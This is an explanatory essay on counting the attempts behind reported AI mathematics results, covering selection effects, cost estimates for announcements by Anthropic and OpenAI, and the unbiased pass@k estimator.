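# How many attempts lie behind reported AI research breakthroughs, and how to account for them

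## What an attempt is and which claims depend on the count

An AI system can attempt the same research problem many times, and many problems at once, and its makers can choose which results to publish. To judge the system from a published result, readers therefore need to know how many attempts it took. This became pressing in 2025 and 2026, when AI systems began to settle open conjectures in mathematics, where outsiders can check a result without knowing how anyone found it. Earlier failures don't change whether a proof is correct, but readers need to know about them to judge how often the system succeeds, at what price and on which problems.

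In August 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the language model Claude, announced a result about the Riemann zeta function, which describes the distribution of the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, then still open, is the conjecture that all the zeros of this function that matter for the primes lie on a single vertical line. Over decades, mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do, and an unreleased research version of Claude raised that figure to 67.2%. A staff member who is not a mathematician had told Claude to try the hypothesis itself. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas without success. When the staff member asked it to try again, Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents (further instances of the model, each with a part of the work), which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's arguments. This work did not settle the hypothesis,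 but it produced the better bound as a by-product.

The bound is almost certainly right, because Claude and another staff member also wrote the proof in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Anthropic's detailed transcripts also show that an AI system can find such a result at least once with very little mathematical help, since the human messages were mostly variants of "keep going". It is much harder to say how often the same version of Claude would find the result again. Depending on how one counts, it came on the second attempt, after 650 failures, or from one of 60 parallel workers. In its post, Anthropic also doesn't report how many other open problems its staff had given the model.

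### Why a second try can succeed

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. This draw, called sampling, is the usual reason ChatGPT gives different answers to the same question, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory the same question should always get the same answer.

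In practice the answers still differ. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, trace this to rounding in the arithmetic and to the way servers split and batch their work. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards. They ran AI coding agents ten times each on 500 software problems, and found that two runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of tokens and then followed different strategies. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. With five attempts at each problem, it solved 52.9% at least once (pass@5), but only 15.5% all five times. So on more than a third of the problems, a set of five attempts included both successes and failures.

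Retrying is also cheap. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave them to OpenAI's GPT models in up to three passes. The median costs per conjecture were $0.97, $0.41 and $1.71, so ten thousand passes at one conjecture would cost about $4,000 to $17,000. The models proposed a proof or counterexample for 82 conjectures on the first pass, 26 more on the second and 17 more on the third. Luck explains only some of the later gains, because the later passes used stronger models that could read the earlier output. No human expert checked the solutions.

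### What counts as one attempt

An attempt is one complete run of an AI system on one problem, from the prompt until the system gives a final answer or exhausts its budget. The transcript is the full record of the attempt, including the prompt, the model's output and its use of tools. The checker determines whether the attempt succeeded, and can be a proof assistant such as Lean, a test suite, a referee or another model. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, budgets and instructions.

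A harness can make many attempts within what its makers report as a single run, which makes counting awkward. Anthropic describes its Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem as one eleven-day run in which a team of Claude agents worked in parallel, writing statements, checking one another's statements and proving them. AI models that attempted the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad often generated several solutions, graded these themselves and kept the strongest. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* compares this to several students working separately and handing in only the best solution.

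Even "one shot" can be ambiguous. OpenAI's account of how its model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry mentions a single pass, but also an automatic grader and a success rate that changed with computing power. Washington University in St. Louis' *The Infinite Monkeys Aren't Random Anymore* infers that "one shot" most plausibly describes the attempt that succeeded, since nobody builds a grader for a process that yields one answer. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because OpenAI could have measured the success rate after the discovery.

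A count of attempts means little without the budget of each. Claude's two sessions on the zeta function produced 31 million output tokens, roughly as many as a thousand of the passes that Jenne and colleagues ran. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom fix the budget in advance. They test models on 68 conjectures taken from the open questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. A model gets one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and must deliver a proof or disproof in Lean. Everything it does within those limits, including delegating work to subagents, counts as part of that attempt.

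Adamczewski and Bloom's software calculated the cost of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra using an older model's lower prices, so unsuccessful attempts ran past the intended cost limit, to an actual cost of $545 to $572. In another attempt that exceeded the limit, the model disproved a conjecture at a cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom left that disproof out of the benchmark score, which stayed at two of 68. With a $500 limit, the score would have been three of 68.

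Counting attempts also requires a rule for crashes. Adamczewski and Bloom exclude attempts cut short by infrastructure failures. That is sensible for measuring a model's ability, but less so for estimating what the system will cost to use.

### Where selection enters

A selection effect is a distortion caused by choosing which cases to show based on how they turned out. With AI results, this selection can happen at four points, and a team can disclose it at one point but not the others.

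The most familiar kind of selection is among attempts at one problem. After their main test, Adamczewski and Bloom let GPT-6 Astra make further attempts with varying budgets and settings. It disproved one conjecture about infinite graphs in all six attempts. It proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which concerns trees inside larger graphs, in one of three. If they had published only two Lean files, readers could not have told which problem the model solved reliably and which it solved only occasionally.

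Selection among problems can hide far more. The problem pool is every problem given to the system, including those it failed to solve, and often nobody outside the project knows its size. A community wiki lists AI results on Erdős problems, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that it doesn't count the problems attempted. Even when the size of the pool is published, it may not yield a success rate. One project screened 700 Erdős conjectures with AI and ended with 13 results. According to *From Solvers to Research*, 13 in 700 is not a success rate, because the 13 include answers that the AI found in existing papers as well as new solutions, and the 700 were merely labeled open in a database.

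In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis together with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on why this differs from earlier successes. Those could have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, whereas people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the test. This largely answers the worry about choosing among problems, but it leaves open how many attempts at the hypothesis failed first. Anthropic's August post documents two failed sessions.

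A team can also select among models or versions of a harness. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system that attempted 33 problems, most of them open questions from mathematicians at ETH Zurich. Execution errors affected three of the ten problems in the first batch, and the developers raised the maximum number of iterations from 10 to 200 for the last batch, a change they disclosed. If they had reported only the last batch, readers would not have seen the earlier runs that went into tuning the system. A harness can still bring real improvement. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), a test on unpublished research questions, found that academic teams can build harnesses that produce better mathematics than the underlying models do alone. The success rate then applies to the model and harness together, and a reader who uses the model alone may get a much lower one.

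Finally, reporting bias arises when people publish successes more often than failures, and it operates across teams as well as within them. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the mathematician Terence Tao said that AI models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Early in 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported on a database that tried to capture some of these failures by tracking AI attempts at Erdős problems. It showed success rates of one to two percent. One team cannot remove this bias by reporting honestly, because many of the missing failures belong to people who published nothing.

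### Five claims, and which of them need the count

An announcement of an AI result can support five different claims. The proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture shows what each one requires.

| Claim | What bears on it in the Erdős–Sós case | Does it need the attempt count? |
|---|---|---|
| The result is correct | Lean accepted the proof | No |
| The system can produce it at least once | One attempt ended in that proof | No |
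| It does so at a stated rate | One success in three attempts | Yes |
| It does so at a stated cost | Spending on all three attempts; the successful one cost $363 | Yes, with the cost of each attempt |
| It would do so on similar problems | Five of 68 conjectures resolved, most of the 68 after repeated attempts | Yes, for the whole problem pool |

A result can be shown to be correct without knowing how many attempts produced it. In July 2026 Alpöge announced on X that he had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebraic geometry, as Monash Lens reported in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Other mathematicians could test the counterexample directly, however it had been found. The later proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as 17 million lines of Lean code without a readable paper. Independent mathematicians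 confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The count is irrelevant to correctness only if the checker is sound, because a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers has more chances to do so with every attempt.

A single success is enough to show that a system can produce a result at least once. But this claim is weaker than it sounds, because any process with some chance of success, however small, will succeed if repeated enough times.

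Leaving out the failures distorts cost figures most. GPT-6 Astra's cheapest disproof of the infinite-graph conjecture cost $47. In the main benchmark run, attempts cost $300 each and the model resolved 3% of conjectures, so Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a resolution at roughly $10,000. Including their additional attempts with the model, they spent over $220,000 in total and resolved five conjectures, or more than $44,000 for each. The last figure is nearly a thousand times the first, though all three are accurate.

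The claim about similar problems depends on how the pool was chosen. Bloom notes that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and had solutions that slightly modified known techniques. Success on those problems is weak evidence of how AI would do on the 68 conjectures, which Bloom picked for difficulty and interest. A random sample, like the one Jenne and colleagues drew, better supports a claim about recent conjectures in general. But it can include carelessly worded conjectures, and some of their models' counterexamples exploited the wording. One used the trivial group, the group with a single element, which whoever posed the conjecture had probably never meant to include.

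### The same proof on attempt 1 and on attempt 10,000

Suppose two laboratories publish the same Lean file proving an open conjecture. One laboratory's system found the proof on attempt 1, the other's on attempt 10,000. Lean accepts both files, and both systems have shown that they can produce the proof, but the costs differ. At $0.97 per attempt, the median cost in Jenne and colleagues' first pass, the first laboratory would spend about $1 and the second $9,700. If every attempt used up a $300 budget, they would spend $300 and $3 million.

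The long search is more informative about the success rate than the success on attempt 1. If attempts are independent, a system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has only about one chance in 22,000 of failing 9,999 times in a row. The second laboratory's system therefore almost certainly has a success rate below one in a thousand on this problem. A success on attempt 1 rules out much less, because even a system that succeeds once in twenty attempts has a 5% chance of succeeding on its first.

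The first laboratory's success would look even less impressive if it had given its system 10,000 problems, made one attempt at each, and published the only proof the system produced. It could truthfully say that the system solved the problem on the first attempt, but it would have made 10,000 attempts in total, as many as its rival.

### What announcements leave out

Tao (2026) gives the fullest statement of the reporting problem in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians. Tao writes that most of the evidence that AI is capable of research did not come from controlled conditions: "successes are announced and failures are not". Announcements also frequently omit the number of attempts, the amount of human guidance, the computing power and the overlap between the problem and earlier literature. Adamczewski and Bloom,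 who designed their benchmark in response, call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". They add that different models are rarely tried on the same problems, so nobody knows which other models could have solved them.

The omissions weaken different claims. Readers can't calculate a success rate without the number of attempts, or estimate the cost without the computing power. Overlap with the literature matters most for predicting whether the system can solve similar problems, because a system that retrieved or lightly adapted a published argument may have nothing to retrieve next time.

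What counts as "the system" depends on human guidance. Alpöge's expertise played a major role in repeated attempts with Claude at the Riemann hypothesis, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports, whereas almost all of the results OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a simple prompt. Anyone can resend a simple prompt and measure how often it succeeds, but a long collaboration between one mathematician and a model is hard to divide into attempts. For such a collaboration, a record of who contributed what would be more useful than a count.

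In the systems' defense, human mathematicians also fail far more often than they publish, and persistent search is useful in itself. When Tao and three colleagues tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, it improved on the best known result in 23 and matched it in 36. One of the four, Javier Gómez-Serrano, told Quanta Magazine that any one of these results might have taken an expert a few months, while the team took a day or two. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest that $10,000 may be a modest price for resolving an important open problem.

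The reply is strongest where checking takes little human effort. Lean can reject 9,999 bad proofs automatically, but First Proof's second round needed a pool of thirty expert referees for 39 submissions. The reply also depends on an accurate cost per result, which is total spending, including spending on failures, divided by the number of results. Only a team that kept a record of its failures can calculate this.

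## Finding out how many attempts lie behind an announcement

Developers rarely publish their failures, so outsiders have to estimate the number of attempts from blog posts, papers, price lists and staff remarks on social media. The estimate is usually a range, and for some of the best-known results of 2026 the range is so wide that nobody outside the company can tell whether the system succeeds often or hardly ever.

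### A procedure for reconstructing the count

1. Write down what the developer disclosed about five things: how many problems the system tried, how many attempts it made at each, how much computing it used, what people did to help, and whether the problems were really open.
2. Mark a gap wherever there is no figure. If a company describes one attempt, the entry is "at least one".
3. For every figure, note what it covers. A cost may cover only the successful attempts, all attempts at the solved problems, or the whole problem pool.
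4. Bound the missing figures from cost, time or documented failures.
5. Give the success rate as a range, and say whether it is per attempt or per problem.

The fourth step uses arithmetic to limit the possible number of attempts. If a team spent B dollars in total and each attempt cost at least c dollars, it made at most B/c attempts. For example, a team that spent $50,000 on attempts costing at least $20 each made at most 2,500 attempts. Time gives a similar limit if the number of parallel workers is known. W workers running for H hours can complete at most WH/h attempts if each attempt takes at least h hours.

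Documented failures give a lower bound on the number of problems attempted. Each failed problem that a developer mentions raises that bound, and so lowers the highest success rate the evidence allows. Many published cost figures cover only the successful attempts, so they can't be used to set an upper bound on the total number of attempts.

### Whether the problem was open

The first step is to check whether the problem was actually unsolved, because a mistake there leads to counting successes that never happened. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The solutions were already in the literature, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts, and Weil deleted the post. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation".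 On that site, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a published solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, but none of the ten solutions was new.

Even a few solved problems mislabeled as open can account for most of a system's successes, because solved problems are much easier for an AI system than unsolved ones. The system can find the paper online or reproduce an argument from its training data. Suppose that 20 problems in a pool of 1,000 are mislabeled, and that a system answers half of these but only 1% of the truly open ones. It will report about 20 successes, of which only about 10 are new, so its apparent success rate is twice the real one. The inflation is greater for weaker systems. One that also answers half of the mislabeled problems but only 0.1% of the open ones will report about 11 successes, of which about one is new.

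Google DeepMind's sweep of the Erdős problems, published in January 2026, is a good real example because the team reported what happened at each stage. This is the project mentioned earlier, with 700 problems and 13 results.

| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problems labeled open that the system tried | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that an AI checker passed as possibly correct | 212 | 30% |
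| Answers that human graders found technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Answers that also addressed the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Solutions that appeared to be new | 5 | 0.7% |

Of the 212 answers that the AI checker passed, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 12 were too ambiguous to grade. Another 50 were technically correct but relied on a reading that Erdős can't have meant. Eight of the remaining 13 problems already had published solutions. A team that stopped at the AI checker could have announced possible solutions to 30% of the problems, more than forty times the share that appeared to be both correct and new.

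The database of AI attempts mentioned earlier, by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, has a success rate of one to two percent, which would mean 7 to 14 successes in a sweep of 700 problems. DeepMind's 13 results fall within that range, but its five new solutions fall below it. Anyone using the database's rate therefore needs to know whether it counts answers that were already in print. The rate also describes the models of early 2026, which later models have surpassed.

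Checking a label requires searching the literature and, ideally, asking a specialist. It helps to know whether the system had web access, and a transcript may show that the system cited the paper containing the answer. Checking again some weeks after the announcement can also help, since experts often recognize earlier work only when they read the new proof.

### The unit distance disproof

The planar unit distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in the plane that can lie exactly distance 1 apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows barely faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number, which disproves the conjecture.

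The label was right in this case. Bloom had put the problem on a public list of the top ten Erdős problems on April 16, about a month before the announcement. Noam Alon, a leading combinatorialist, considered it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. Both comments appear in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, a companion paper by nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom.

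Human help is also fairly well documented. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI says the model was general-purpose and had no harness designed to search through proof strategies. That makes it less likely that the "one shot" included thousands of attempts within a single run, though this doesn't show how many runs there were.

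The largest gap in OpenAI's disclosure is the number of problems it tried. OpenAI wrote that it had tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but didn't say how many the collection contained or how many others the model solved. If the collection was Bloom's top ten, one success is a rate of 10%. If it was every problem on the site still labelled "open", about 700 when DeepMind ran its sweep, the rate is 0.14%. Further unannounced solutions would raise either figure. Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians, wrote that the best autonomous AI mathematics had come from "trawling through entire problem lists". This suggests the larger pool, but Litt was describing the general practice and may not have known the size of this collection.

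After verifying the proof, OpenAI ran its models on this one problem again with different amounts of computing power and published the success rates in a chart. Such a test can show whether the disproof was a fluke, but it can't replace the missing success rate for the whole collection, because OpenAI picked this problem after the model had solved it. Suppose that, in a pool of 100 problems, the model solves ten half the time and the other 90 never. If it tries each problem once, it will solve about five, a success rate of about 5%. Retesting one of those five would give a success rate of about 50%.

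Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist and another of the nine, explained why the number of attempts affects how impressive the result is. Gowers at first thought that the model had proved Erdős's bound, and was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, since a computer might do that "by trying lots of things and at some point getting lucky". Gowers stressed that this was only imaginable, and did not claim that it had happened.

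Gowers also sketched a way to make the idea precise, starting with the length k, in bits, of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct a proof. "Look for a counterexample" might be a one-bit hint, as the alternative is to look for a proof. An expert without the hints could try all 2^k possible hint sequences, so Gowers suggested measuring difficulty by something like 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to finish the proof with the right hints. By this reasoning, 1,000 attempts in different directions may help a system as much as ten bits of hints, because 2^10 is 1,024. Gowers guessed that the unit distance disproof needed a fairly short set of hints, which would put it within reach of a broad search.

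### Ten results for $2,000

At the start of August 2026, OpenAI released ten results by an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. They included new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture about certain infinite groups. Reports of the cost differed by a factor of ten. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* put the total at $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a post on a widely read programming blog, put the cost at $2,000 per problem.

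The total is right. OpenAI's announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, applies the figure to the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems". The average is $200 per result.

The figure covers the tokens "needed to find solutions", which would not normally include those used on problems that the model failed to solve, and may not include those used in failed attempts at the ten problems either. OpenAI describes writing the papers and formalizing the proofs in Lean as later steps, so these probably cost extra. It also calculated the cost at the prices of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison got the price per problem wrong but rightly asked how many other problems OpenAI had spent money on without solving them. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* made the same complaint, calling the denominator the "missing number".

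In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not spent much on each. The plural "problems" implies at least two failures in addition to the ten successes, so OpenAI tried at least 12 problems and solved at most 83% of them. This bound is valid but too loose to be of much use. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried, which would mean it tried at least 200 to 1,000.

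If each failure cost as much as the average success, a pool of that size would have cost $40,000 to $200,000, or $4,000 to $20,000 per result, which is 20 to 100 times the $200 that the announcement suggests. This estimate depends on a guess about the pool, and failures may well cost more than successes, since a system that finds nothing often runs until its budget is gone.

Within a day, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, gave the ten problems to Claude Fable in a second test, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and had solutions to five after 24 hours. This result can't be used to compare Fable with Astra, though some commentators concluded from it that Astra was no great advance. The ten problems were on the list because Astra had solved them, so Astra was bound to score ten out of ten, and Fable was tested only on problems that an AI model was already known to be able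 to solve. A fair comparison would require running both models on OpenAI's full list, including the failures. Mowshowitz argues that it would have been more responsible for OpenAI to give its existing model Sol the same problems with a similar budget.

Other failed attempts do not appear in any company's records. Henry Yuen, whose 2016 theorem was the starting point for one of the ten results, had tried GPT-5.5 on the same question about a month earlier, and it made little progress. This attempt is known only because Yuen mentioned it when reacting to the news.

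OpenAI also had to correct its description of the problems, which it first said had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Mathematicians told Scientific American that two of the results relied on recent ideas without properly crediting them. The sphere-packing proof used an argument from a 2016 paper, and a key step in the group theory result combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. OpenAI changed its wording and said it would update the paper. Unlike the ten problems of October 2025, though, these really had been open.

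### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes equations

In September 2026 OpenAI was much more open about computing power. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, with fluid speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The company had set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and "a few other high-impact problems". The agents used about 300 billion output tokens, of which about 130 billion went to Navier–Stokes. The group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

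These figures allow a better cost estimate than the August announcement did. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million at the same prices. This is consistent with the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI executives mentioned, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The estimate can't be exact, because the internal model was more capable than Astra and has no public price. But OpenAI gave the total for all the problems it tried, so readers can include the failures in their estimate.

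The success rate is harder to state. The agents solved one of the six Millennium problems open at the time, but they did not have an equal chance at all six. OpenAI had also added some "easier" problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved that question in about 50 hours. Staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems. One success in six is therefore weak evidence of how the system would have done on the other five with the same resources.

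It isn't clear what to count as an attempt either. OpenAI divided the agents into groups and gave different groups different versions of the problem, some calling for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a disproof. The system succeeded on its first attempt if the whole effort counts as one, but if each group made a separate attempt, there were several failures, and perhaps many. OpenAI did not say how many groups there were. Counting agent-hours avoids this choice. The Euler result took at most about 5,000 agent-hours (100 agents for 50 hours), and the group that solved Navier–Stokes used at most about 880,000 (10,000 agents for 88 hours). The second figure is probably far too high, because staff moved many of the agents into that group later.

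People also steered the search. They gave agents the Euler solution, encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. Partway through, they switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model. Someone who runs the same model once with only the problem statement should not expect the same result.

Outside information also influenced the choice of problem. OpenAI started after hearing a rumor that two Millennium problems had been solved. It later learned that the rumor concerned work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved a different version of the Euler question after almost a year of work with Claude and Codex. Buckmaster publicly asked whether OpenAI had followed a direction it had learned about from the pair. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw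 the work before its release, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. OpenAI's token count does not include the pair's work.

### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems and, for the first time among these announcements, gave the number of problems attempted. OpenAI writes in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had taken advice from an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), an analysis published four days after the release, puts the pool at about 4,000 problems. The success rate per problem depends on what counts as a success.

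| What counts as a success | Number of problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any released result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | about 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean certificate | about 156 | 3.9% |

The choice between these definitions matters more than the errors found so far. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Excluding the three withdrawn proofs lowers the overall rate from 9.3% to 9.2%. If all 14 repairs had also failed, the rate would be 8.9%. It could fall further, because about 216 results had no complete Lean certificate, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the other 156 matched the original problems.

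Leech and colleagues also note that 9.3% is well below the 45% that OpenAI had reported in an earlier announcement. They don't say which problems the 45% referred to, so the comparison means little. The earlier problems may have been easier, or OpenAI may have counted successes differently. We therefore can't conclude that the model had become worse, or that a model with a reported 45% success rate would solve 1,800 of these 4,000 problems.

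OpenAI disclosed that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. As in August, the average leaves out the failures, but this time the number of problems tried is known. If a failure used as much computing as a success, 4,000 problems would have cost $400,000 to $4 million. That is about $1,100 to $10,800 per released result, or $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. The true figures are higher if OpenAI made several attempts at each problem, but the number of attempts per problem is still unknown.

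The average also has at least one large exception. The best-known result in the release showed that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a strip where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. OpenAI said this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take that to mean it needed far more than three hours of computing. A result obtained with special effort should not count toward the standard procedure's success rate. One such case among 372 barely changes that rate, but a reader can't easily tell whether there were others, because OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

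Even so, the release weakens two common suspicions about AI mathematics, that the systems succeed only on obscure problems and, as Gowers raised, that a computer might stumble on counterexamples by luck. The 372 results include 90 from a list of the 500 most important open problems, so the model solved, at least in part, 18% of that list, about twice its rate on the whole pool. AI models ranked the problems, so the list is only a rough guide to importance. Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples.

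### Recent results without a count

For the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, we have a description of the human help but no count of attempts. In the statement Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes choosing the two ideas to combine and guiding the work to the right setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have done it alone, and that the proof took months of guidance by an exceptional mathematician. Readers can't work out from either account how often Claude would succeed with a different mathematician, or with none.

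Alpöge also gave a 41-day timeline of the advances behind the proof, from October 6 to November 16. The first entry is a result that OpenAI had announced, so part of the search took place at another company. The dates don't limit how much computing the work could have used, because the timeline omits the number of agents running in parallel. One agent running throughout would have worked for 984 hours, while 10,000 agents would have worked for nearly ten million. On the day of the announcement, Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) pointed out that Alpöge had not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power the work used. In August, by contrast, Anthropic had published the number of failed ideas and the token total for its weaker result on the zeta function.

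Even less is known about the attempts behind OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's standard smooth structure. On December 5, GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released six papers, dated December 4, and a Lean proof of the central theorem. No figure for attempts or computing power seems to have been public by then, so the status of the problem is the only entry in the procedure that can be filled in.

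The same procedure works outside mathematics. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens using Claude Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in cryptography, according to Willison. If each attempt had cost $300, the limit in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, that sum would have paid for 333 attempts, but it could also have paid for a few very long ones. One prompt began "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit", so a person had already given the model this instruction at least once and was probably rejecting findings that seemed too easy. Any findings rejected this way also count as attempts, even though they met the model's standard.

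## Calculating success rates from repeated attempts

Even a complete record of attempts can yield very different success rates. A system that solves a problem in two of 20 attempts has a 10% success rate per attempt, but a user who runs it five times has a much better chance of getting a solution. Researchers usually measure that chance with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds.

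If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1−p)^k, so pass@k is 1−(1−p)^k. With p = 10%, pass@5 is 41% and pass@20 is 88%. In practice p is unknown, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts.

### Estimating pass@k

The obvious method is to make exactly k attempts at each problem and count the problems solved at least once. This wastes information, because a problem gets the same score whether one attempt succeeded or all of them did. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced what is now the standard estimator. They made n attempts at each problem, with n at least as large as k, counted the c successes, and calculated

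pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a whole problem pool, they averaged the result over the problems.

The formula comes from picking k of the n attempts at random. There are C(n, k) possible picks, and C(n−c, k) of them contain only failures, so C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) is the share of picks without a success. Each pick is a set of k independent attempts, so before the experiment its chance of containing only failures is (1−p)^k. The expected share of such picks is therefore also (1−p)^k, even though the picks overlap. This makes the estimator unbiased, meaning it gives the true pass@k on average over many repetitions of the experiment.

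Suppose n = 20 attempts produce c = 2 successes, and we want pass@5. There are C(20, 5) = 15,504 ways to pick five attempts, and C(18, 5) = 8,568 of them contain only failures. That is 55.3% of the picks, so the estimate is 44.7%. Putting the observed rate of 2/20 into the simpler formula gives only 41.0% (1−0.9^5).

The two figures differ because the estimator picks five different attempts, while the simpler formula allows the same attempt to be picked more than once. In both, the first pick has an 18/20 chance of being a failure. With the estimator, each failure picked lowers the chance that the next pick is also a failure, to 17/19, then 16/18, and so on. The simpler formula keeps the chance at 18/20 for every pick.

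The 41.0% would be correct if p were exactly 10%, but we can't be sure of that from two successes in 20 attempts. Even if p is 10%, the number of successes varies between experiments. Over many experiments, the simpler formula averages 37.8%, because low counts reduce its estimate more than high counts raise it, while the unbiased estimator averages 41.0%. Chen and colleagues found that some of the underestimate remains even when n is more than five times k. The underestimate shrinks as n grows, so a developer using the simpler formula can make a system look better just by running more attempts.

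An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. With one success instead of two, the estimate of pass@5 would have been 25%, and with three it would have been 60%. A standard 95% confidence interval for p runs from 1.2% to 31.7%, which corresponds to a pass@5 between 6% and 85%. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends making at least 2k to 4k attempts. That can be enough for an average over many problems, but our example has n = 4k and its estimate for a single problem is still very imprecise. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the estimator's variance, which can be used to calculate error bars.

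The formula also requires independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes evaluations that set n to the number of tests run on a single program. A program that passes 18 of 20 tests counts as one attempt, which probably failed. Attempts also aren't independent when later ones have access to earlier output, as in Jenne and colleagues' three passes. For such a sequence, researchers can report the share of problems solved after each pass, but shouldn't call it pass@3.

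### Other ways to score several attempts

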